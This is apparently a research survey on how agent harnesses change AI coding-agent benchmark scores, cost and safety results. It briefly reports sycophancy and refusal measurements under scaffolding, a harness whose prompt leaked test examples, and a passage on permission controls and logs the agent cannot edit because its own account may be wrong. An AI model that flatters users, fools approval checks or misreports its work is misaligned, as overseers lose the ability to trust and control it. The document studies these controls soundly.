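Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, where two models change places between two harnesses. Each score rests on 200 attempts, so a half-point lead is a difference of one attempt. Three of the six reversals depend on such a lead, either GLM-5.1's over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness or Kimi K2.6's over GPT-5.4 in the improved one. Both pairs tied in the first run, so that run alone shows three reversals.

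In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three open models, including Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2, ten times per setting on all 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.4 points. On 100 tasks it would be √5 times as large, or 3.1 points, and averaging two runs would reduce it to 2.2. Noise of this size alone would add about 1.1 squared points to the model effect, 1.1 to the harness effect and 2.2 to the interaction. The model effect and the interaction in the grid are each smaller than the amount noise would add, so both could be noise alone. The harness effect is fifteen times the amount noise would add.

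Zhang and colleagues' own repeats were far steadier. In each of their nine pairs of runs, the two totals differed by at most one task in 100, which is surprisingly close. When Liu and Han (2026) reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on tasks from the same benchmark in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 6 to 8% of the outcomes changed. At that rate, all nine pairs of totals would agree this closely less than once in a thousand experiments.

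Repeating the same 100 tasks also can't show how the scores would change with different tasks. If two harnesses produce different outcomes on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is a little over 4 points. The average gain of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness is more than twice that. The largest gap between two models in one harness is 5 points, barely more than one standard error. The harness effect is therefore probably real, but the experiment can't show which of the three models is best.

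### Harnesses that people use

An experimenter can make harnesses as different as she likes. Comparisons of finished products have mostly found smaller differences.

In February 2026 METR tested whether its harnesses were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop, while its Triframe harness uses subagents to suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before it executes the best one. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

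METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the results and recalculates the horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Neither figure proves that the harnesses are equal, because a bootstrap on few or noisy tasks can come out near 50% even when a real difference exists. METR also cautions that its wrappers for the two products were rough and that people normally use both interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. The GPT-5-Codex model might do much better in Codex than plain GPT-5, although METR's researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A shortage of tokens probably wasn't the problem, since quadrupling the budget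 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result.

Liu and Han's October 2026 experiment is larger and has a better control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran each model in an unchanged harness. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs in Claude Code. It passed 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

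On the other 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. But a single run can easily be misleading. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. When Liu and Han repeated the test, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Anyone who had only the second run would have attributed that gap to the harness.

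Two large effects did appear, both with OpenCode. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard ones. So an average near zero can hide differences that matter to someone using one particular model.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found similarly small gaps between other harnesses. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 terminal tasks. Qwen passed 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax passed 38%, 46% and 46%. With 50 tasks and one run each, the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the choice of harness may make no difference or a very large one.

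### Evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards contain many more models and harnesses, but few teams run the same model in several harnesses. Bulut analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness. For those 93, there is no way to tell from the data how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the harness.

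Bulut therefore focused on the 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlap. In those runs, the model accounts for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. The intervals are wide, from 54 to 93% for the model and from 2 to 39% for the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose leaderboard requires five attempts at each task, the corresponding shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

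These figures point the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues' result, but they don't necessarily contradict it, because the leaderboard's models span three years of progress. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also uses SWE-bench leaderboard data, but measures typical gaps instead of total variance. Among models that appear in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness is 15.6 points. The median gap between the best and worst model within one harness is 12.0 points. Resubmissions of the same model and harness at different dates differ by a median of 5.4 points, so noise and small updates can't explain all of the 15.6-point gap. But teams also put different amounts of effort into their harnesses, and some tuned the harness and model together.

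The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is meant to fix the lack of overlap by running the agents itself. Its common evaluation program runs any agent that offers a small standard interface, and records every model call and its cost. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. The models, which include GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old.

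On two of its benchmarks, HAL compared a harness built for that benchmark with a generalist harness. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. HAL also excluded one customer-service harness after an inspection of its trajectories showed that its prompt contained examples from the test.

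Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data to compare the contributions of models and harnesses. Their regression predicts accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, with accuracy put on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. These two predictors explain about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the harness explained more of the remaining variance than adding the identity of the model.

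This result depends heavily on HAL's generalist harness. Most of the specialised harnesses run on only one benchmark, so separating a harness's effect from the benchmark's difficulty requires comparing it with another harness on the same benchmark, usually the generalist. If the generalist is poor, every specialised harness looks good. Gundlach and colleagues say that many of their results are relative to this baseline, and that a baseline without tools would have made the others look amazing. The regression also holds cost constant, although the choice of harness strongly affects cost. It therefore measures how accurate a harness is at a given cost, and a harness that reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens counts as better.

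### Cost

Harnesses often differ more in token use than in accuracy. Vats and Golev report that with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens for each task it solved and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40. The ratio for MiniMax M2.5 was similar.

Goose probably used more tokens than its reported total of about 13,500 per attempt, which is only 750 for each of its 18 turns. An agent normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history with every call. Liu and Han measured the instructions and tool descriptions alone at 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the leanest of their harnesses, and at 7,000 in OpenCode. Goose's counter probably left out most of the input it resends. Vats and Golev used the token counts that each harness reported, and they mention differences in accounting as one likely cause of the gap.

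Liu and Han counted each attempt's tokens and applied the same price list to all three harnesses. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable gain in accuracy. These differences come from the fixed text sent with each call, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's fixed text is about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps and Claude Code needed 104, and mini-SWE-agent's growing history made it use the most tokens of the three.

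*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness's effect depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses tested.

HAL's best-known cost comparison is harder to interpret because the two agents differ in both model and harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use on the web-browsing benchmark cost $1,577, while testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, and their scores were 2 points apart. The ninefold difference in cost therefore includes the difference between two companies' prices.

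### Safety scores

Developers usually test a model's safety by asking it questions directly, and then sell it for use inside agents. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same when a model runs inside a harness. He registered his hypotheses in advance, collected 62,808 answers from six models available in February 2026, and analysed 60,112 of them. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Each model answered directly and in three simple harnesses.

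Two of the harnesses made almost no difference on average. One was a ReAct loop with a few local tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no change. The third harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

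The drop probably has more to do with the test than with the models' values. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question, so the separate calls answered an open question. In a further experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions in both formats. On the bias questions, 94.3% of answers were safe with options and 99.2% without. On the sycophancy questions, the shares were 33.7% and 53.3%. The two formats were scored differently, which may explain part of these gaps.

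The averages also don't show how differently the same harness can affect different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a developer who tested only one of them would have been misled about the other.

The harness can therefore change measured safety as well as measured ability. But Gringras tested only short questions and simple harnesses, so his results don't show whether an agent with real tools is more likely to delete files or leak data in one product than in another.

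### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which models researchers choose and how they express the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and reports that the harness explains 0.3% of the variance and the model 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues' 88% is a share of the variance between nine averages, whereas the 0.3% is a share of the variance in single pass-or-fail outcomes. Most of the variance in single outcomes comes from differences between tasks and from chance.

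Both can be converted into points. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome can't exceed 2,500 squared points, so the 0.3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is at most 7.5, which makes the standard deviation between harnesses at most 2.7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment it is √16.7, or 4.1 points. The standard deviation between models is up to 8.2 points in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and only 0.7 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments therefore give fairly similar estimates for harnesses but differ about tenfold on models, because Zhang and colleagues selected models that were nearly equal. The same caution applies to Gringras's finding that the harness explains 0.5% of the variance in safety outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, since those shares also depend on what was compared.

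Some large score gaps come from defects. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is associated with a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. After the limit was raised on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the limit contributed to the deficit, but the increase could be due to chance. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

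In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. The lower score may be due to a bug or to a bad match between the model and the harness.

A defect in a harness matters as much as any other property to someone who has to use it tomorrow. But the defect can obscure whether planning tools or context compression help agents, so to answer that question the engineer should fix it and run the comparison again. Removing a feature is a more direct test. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks.

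The kind of task matters too. A coding agent can do nearly everything with a shell, which even the simplest harness provides, but other work may need more support. Wang and colleagues tested five open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as searching long patient records and resolving insurance denials on websites. The harness and its interaction with the model together explained about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no harness was consistently best. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in the quality of its answers.

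*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise finds that the harness matters more on some benchmarks than on others. It also suggests that changing the harness can alter which tasks an agent solves without raising the total. Liu and Han looked for this effect with two Qwen models on the difficult coding tasks and found no sign of it. A task that only one harness had solved in the first run was no more likely than chance to go to the same harness in the second. Without reruns, it is easy to mistake luck on a task for a strength of the harness.

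Small samples can also produce large gaps between harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 26.7 points higher in one customer-service harness than in another. The test had 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the gap amounts to four tasks.

### Choosing a comparison

A locked-harness comparison suits ranking models for use in a known harness. A company that has settled on OpenCode should test every candidate model in OpenCode, because Liu and Han's results show that the harness can lose 9 points with one model and gain 14 with another. A locked harness is also the cheapest way to follow models over time, and a simple public harness is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Bulut found that, on the two leaderboards, a model's estimated contribution across other harnesses correlates at 0.95 with its ability in the reference harness.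 Because the models differ widely in strength, close competitors could still change places despite the high correlation.

A factorial comparison is the right design for general causal claims, such as "this model is better" or "this harness adds 8 points". Zhang and colleagues' minimum of two models and two harnesses can reveal a large interaction, but the results will depend on which ones the tester picks. The models should cover the range the claim is about, and the harnesses should be ones people might use. Each model-harness pair also needs at least one rerun. Liu and Han calculate that with 445 tasks and a single run per harness, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, a tester would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time.

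Statistical models can't yet fill in the missing cells of such a grid accurately enough to decide close cases. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 model-harness pairs from other runs that shared either the model or the harness, and missed by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the model's other runs did about as well.

To measure the most a model can do, testers should try several harnesses for each model and keep the best, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend. One fixed harness can badly underestimate a model. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Underestimates matter most when a low score would reassure people that a model can't do something dangerous.

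When a tester tries several harnesses and reports the best score, that score tends to be too high because of luck. If three harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the three will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Every model should get the same amount of searching and tuning, or the comparison will favor the developer who tried the most harnesses.

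## Whether better models depend less on the harness

The model view predicts that the gap between good and bad harnesses will narrow as models improve, while the system view predicts that harder tasks will keep it open. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because the gap in percentage points can shrink even when a harness still prevents the same share of failures. A harness that prevents half of a model's failures adds 25 points if the model succeeds 50% of the time without it, but only 5 points if the model already succeeds 90% of the time.

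### Average scores and finished work

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses that people use, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose. The researchers wrote 300 tasks in areas such as business operations, research and software engineering. Ten models attempted the 274 general tasks in every harness, and seven of those models also attempted the other 26, which involve images or other media. Each model attempted each of its tasks once per harness, for 20,454 runs in total.

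Each task has three to seven modules, such as an updated database or a consistent report, and code checks the final files and records. A module passes only if all its checks pass. The score for a task is

Q = g × Σ w_j x_j

where x_j is 1 if module j passes and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_j add up to 1. The safety gate g is normally 1, but falls to 0 if the agent tampers with protected files, discloses sensitive data or does something the task prohibits. In a task about cleaning sales data, an agent that gets everything right except the report, which has a weight of 0.21, scores 0.79.

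The table shows the results on the general tasks. The third column is the standard deviation of a model's seven mean scores, one for each harness. The last column is the difference between the share of tasks the model completed in full with its best harness and the share it completed with its worst.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across harnesses | Gap in full completion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
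| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |

Models with higher mean scores varied less across harnesses, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of −0.76. Much of this correlation comes from the two weakest models, Qwen and Gemma. Without Qwen it is −0.67, and without either it is −0.52, which could easily be chance with only eight models. Within the GPT-5.6 family the pattern reverses, with Sol both the strongest and the most variable, but these differences are too small to interpret. Yao and colleagues' confidence intervals for two pairs of harnesses imply that each mean score is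 uncertain by about 1.2 points, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.

Agents fully completed only 26% of the general tasks, and by this measure stronger models were about as sensitive to the harness as weaker ones (a correlation of +0.16). By the same reasoning as before, seven equally good harnesses would typically differ by 4 to 5 points through luck. The gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore be due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the gaps of 9 points for Sol and 13.5 points for the two GLM models.

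Because of partial credit, a model can score about the same in two harnesses but finish more tasks in one of them. In a task about reviewing expense claims against a policy, models made the main rulings correctly in 64 of the 70 model-harness pairs, but in 21 of those they left out an exception they should have cited. Four models cited the exception in every harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited it in only three. A strong model can do most of a task in almost any harness, but whether it finishes the task may still depend on the harness.

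Matching the harness to the model has a modest practical benefit. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left mean scores almost unchanged.

Qwen3.8-27B depends on the harness in a way that better models don't. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the 261 Goose runs that the researchers inspected, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to a file reader. OpenCode has a file reader. In Goose, other models read the same files through the shell.

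### Harder tasks

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, directly tested the model view's prediction, which he registered in advance, that more capable models would show smaller gaps between harnesses. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each, in three harnesses.

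The first harness is a standard ReAct loop. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, has the same model alternate between planning, acting and judging the result. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding runs that a software defect ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
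|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

At Level 1, the prediction held among the Anthropic models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three gained most from a better harness. Starace concludes that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve." By contrast, GPT-5.5, which is not an Anthropic model, had the highest ReAct score of the five models and the smallest gap, 6 points, which could be due to chance.

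The 28-point figure is an unreliable measure of the benefit of planning because the harnesses had different tools. The ReAct harness had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor, so Opus may have gained from the tools rather than from the planning. Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, and their Level 2 gap was 1 point for Opus and 26 for Haiku. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, and it supports the hypothesis that Starace rejected, at least for Anthropic's models.

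The software defect makes the size of the gap more uncertain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own programming library couldn't read, which ended 314 runs early, all of them with Anthropic models in the two planning harnesses. Counting these runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is too optimistic if long, difficult runs hit the defect more often. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

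Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, although his registered plan had it on. A separate planning step probably helps more when the model can't reason before it acts, so the results may overstate what these harnesses add in normal use. Other errors, such as contexts that grew too long, reduced the completed runs to 5,907 of the planned 6,255. Of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level, 15 were incomplete, and all 15 used Anthropic models.

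### New models in old harnesses

A harness can also limit a strong model's performance. In late 2025, the HAL leaderboard team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of paper-reproduction tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the harness built for the benchmark and 78% in Claude Code. After the team corrected grading errors, the score in Claude Code rose to 95%. With earlier models, the benchmark's own harness had usually outscored HAL's generalist one.

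The HAL team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones. If tuning were the main cause, models should generally do best in their makers' harnesses, and a test in a common harness would underestimate them.

Later results don't show that models generally do better in their own developer's harness. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra both had their second-lowest mean score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Both scored highest in Codex on the media tasks, but there are only 26 of those. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, where Claude Code came last of nine hand-built harnesses with 58.0%. In Liu and Han's runs on hard coding tasks, Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code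 than in OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent.

The other explanation matches Noam Brown's experience that machinery built for older models made reasoning models perform worse. But Claude Code is an elaborate harness, so the CORE-Bench result is better evidence for replacing old harnesses than for working without a harness.

### Harnesses that models improve

Even if agents go on needing harnesses, they may need fewer people to write them. Several groups now have a model improve a harness automatically, usually in a cycle like this:

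1. The current harness runs on a set of development tasks, and a program saves the scores and trajectories.
2. A coding agent reads the trajectories and looks for the part of the harness that caused the failures.
3. The agent edits the harness's code.
4. The new version runs on the development tasks, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers test the chosen version on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search.

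In the address task, the coding agent might notice that many failed runs contain the message "tool unavailable" after an attempted update. It could trace the message to the rule that retries every failed call, and change the rule so that the model sees the postcode error.

The diagnosis in step 2 is the hardest part to automate. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) builds a system for observing runs to help with this diagnosis. According to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the method uses detailed records to find where the loop fails and which component should change.

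Lee and colleagues give the strongest evidence that these records matter. Their coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can search a folder containing the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier harness. On a text-classification problem, the best harness it found scored 56.7% on the development tasks. When the agent could see only code and scores, its best harness scored 41.3%. Adding written summaries of the runs didn't help, and the best score was 38.7%.

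The gains partly carried over to new tasks and models. On nine classification datasets not used in the search, the chosen harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. Another search produced a harness that looks up solved problems to help with olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, five models scored an average of 4.7 points higher with this harness than with no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than with a standard text search. Four of the five models had not been used to choose the harness.

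Lee and colleagues' best-known result, on Terminal-Bench 2, is weaker evidence. Their search started from existing harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA to 76.4%, and Haiku 4.5's from 33.7% to 37.6%. But the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may come from fitting the harness to those tasks. The researchers checked the code for copied answers, which would catch only the most obvious overfitting.

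*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each started from a minimal harness with a shell and used 160 development tasks to improve it. On 448 held-out tasks, the harness from the best of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of harnesses built by people scored 47.5. Most of the gain from Sol's harness came from search tasks, for which Sol added tools to search and read the web. Scores on office tasks rose by only 3 points.

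Huang and colleagues also varied the model that used the harness, which tests more directly whether stronger models gain less. With GLM-5.2 as the engineer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 15.3 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 13.8 and GLM-5.2 itself 10.4. With Qwen3.7-Max as the engineer, the same three models gained 14.0, 11.8 and 4.7 points. In both series, the models that scored higher in the starting harness gained less, which fits the model view. However, the results come from single runs, and the gains are probably larger than on an ordinary set of tasks because the researchers kept only tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher.

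### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a striking example of a better model replacing a better harness. The benchmark consists of small games on a coloured grid, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each completed level is scored as 100 × (human actions / agent actions)², so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25 points. Later levels count for more.

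*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) collects scores for two successive models on a benchmark of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that people had developed for the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, its successor, scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard in a simple harness. Within one generation, the specialised engineering had become almost unnecessary for these games. However, the two simple-harness scores may not come from the same games, and models may have seen the public ones in training. Even the simple harnesses also preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next, which was important.

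In their own experiment, Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a model can build such a harness and then improve it without human help. They used nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had each combination build three separate harnesses. After playing five development games, the model could revise its harness, and then revise it once more. They tested all 81 versions on those five games and 20 others, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

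The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the unfamiliar ones. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful gain. Of the 27 harnesses, 15 scored higher on the unfamiliar games after the revisions and 12 scored lower. Many of these changes could be noise, because one harness's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points over ten runs with no changes.

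The models never chose to keep an existing version, although the instructions allowed it. When the researchers picked the version that had scored best on the development games, the average gain on the unfamiliar games rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, it suggests that an automated improver should compare each new version with the old one and be able to reject the new one.

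The researchers also swapped harnesses between models. Harnesses that Sol had built did not improve the play of the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. This complicates the idea that harnesses mainly make up for weak models, because a model may need to be fairly capable before a sophisticated harness helps it at all. Sol itself scored close to zero in harnesses that Sonnet 5 had built.

### What a model could take over

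*Code as Agent Harness* lists the parts of a harness that engineers can change, including planning, memory, retrieval, checks, sandbox settings, permissions and human review. Better models could take over some of these but not others.

Planning is the clearest candidate for work that could move from the harness to the model. A model that reasons before it acts can make its own plan and change it when something goes wrong, so a fixed planning step in the harness may add little. The model could also choose what to keep in its context, as in the recursive language models that Prime Intellect favours, although the harness would still have to store the material.

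A fixed rule for managing context can seriously disrupt a model's work. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness. In 38 of them, compaction replaced a tool's results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't write any of its solution until its 46th request. A better model might have found a way around the problem sooner, but compaction would have hidden the results from it too.

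Permissions are different because they have to work when the model is wrong. Suppose an agent may issue refunds only with a manager's approval. A misleading email could convince even a very good model that the manager had already agreed, but a control in the harness or the payment system would still block the refund. Isolation similarly limits the damage when an agent runs a harmful command. Companies may need permissions and isolation more as models improve, because they will trust better agents with more valuable systems.

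Durable records also have to be kept outside the model. If the program crashes after the agent has changed Ana Ruiz's address, a saved record shows whether the confirmation message went out. A better model can write more useful notes, but other software has to store them. An investigator needs a log that the agent can't edit, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

Benchmark scores reflect little of the value of these controls. On Harness-Bench, a careful model that avoids a prohibited action gets the same score as a careless one whose harness blocks the action. Two harnesses with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to use.

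### A test on current models

A tester could settle the question by running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7, 5 and 5.5 in both a thin harness and an elaborate one. Every run should have reasoning switched on and use the same tools, permissions and token budget. The thin harness should preserve the model's reasoning between calls, since ARC-AGI-3 suggests that losing it would handicap even a very good model.

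The tester should also remove planning, compaction and self-checks from the elaborate harness one at a time. If removing the planning step hurts the older models but not the newest, the newest probably do that planning themselves. A comparison of whole harnesses can't show this, because the effects of a useful part and a harmful one may cancel out.

The test would need two sets of unpublished tasks. Every model would attempt the first set, and the second would be hard enough that the newest models fail about half the time. For each model, the tester would calculate the share of the thin harness's failures that the elaborate harness prevents, and the difference in points between the two harnesses' scores. If the model view is right, this share will fall with each generation on both sets. If it falls on the first set but the newest models still gain a lot on the second, the system view is right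 that harder work creates new uses for a harness.

The experiment would need roughly 900 tasks to detect a 5-point change in the gap between two harnesses from one model to the next. That is about twice the 445 tasks that Liu and Han's estimate gives for a single gap, because the uncertainty in both gaps adds up. An experiment on hard tasks would need more tasks, or several runs of each, because their outcomes vary more from run to run.

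## Training a model through a harness

A newer model may need less help from a harness because it is more capable in general, or because its developer trained it in a similar harness. An improvement from training in one harness may shrink or disappear when the model runs in another.

Developers who wanted to train an agent with reinforcement learning used to have to rebuild its loop inside the training program. This is hard with products like Claude Code or Codex because their code is complicated, and a simplified copy behaves differently from the product. *Agent Lightning* (2025) describes a way to keep the two programs separate, in which the agent runs as usual and the training program uses the agent's calls to the model as training data. Several frameworks have since adopted this approach.

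### From model calls to a weight update

Every harness has to send its requests to a model somewhere. The training system puts a *proxy* there, a program that takes the place of the model's usual service. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe a proxy that works with Claude Code, Codex and other coding harnesses. For the address task, one training step in such a system would go roughly as follows:

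1. A server starts eight isolated copies of the customer database and runs the harness on each. The only change to the harness is a setting that directs its model calls to the proxy.
2. The proxy detects whether a request is in Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format, converts it to a common format and passes it to the server that runs the model.
3. The proxy stores the exact tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) of the context and the output, along with the probability the model gave to each output token.
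4. The proxy converts the output back to the format the harness expects. The harness carries out the tool call and continues.
5. When a run ends, the grader checks record 4417 and any other effects, and gives a reward.
6. Another program joins the stored calls into trajectories and attaches the reward.
7. The training algorithm calculates the advantages and updates the weights, and the model server loads the new version.

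The algorithm needs the stored probabilities to limit the size of each update. For an output token a_t in context c_t, it calculates the ratio

ρ_t = π_new(a_t | c_t) / π_old(a_t | c_t)

and maximises min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. Say ε is 0.2 and the model gave a token a probability of 0.20 during a successful run. Once training has raised that probability to 0.24, raising it further brings no benefit. The calculation is only correct if it uses the same tokens and contexts as the run did. A mask leaves out tool results and any other text the model didn't write.

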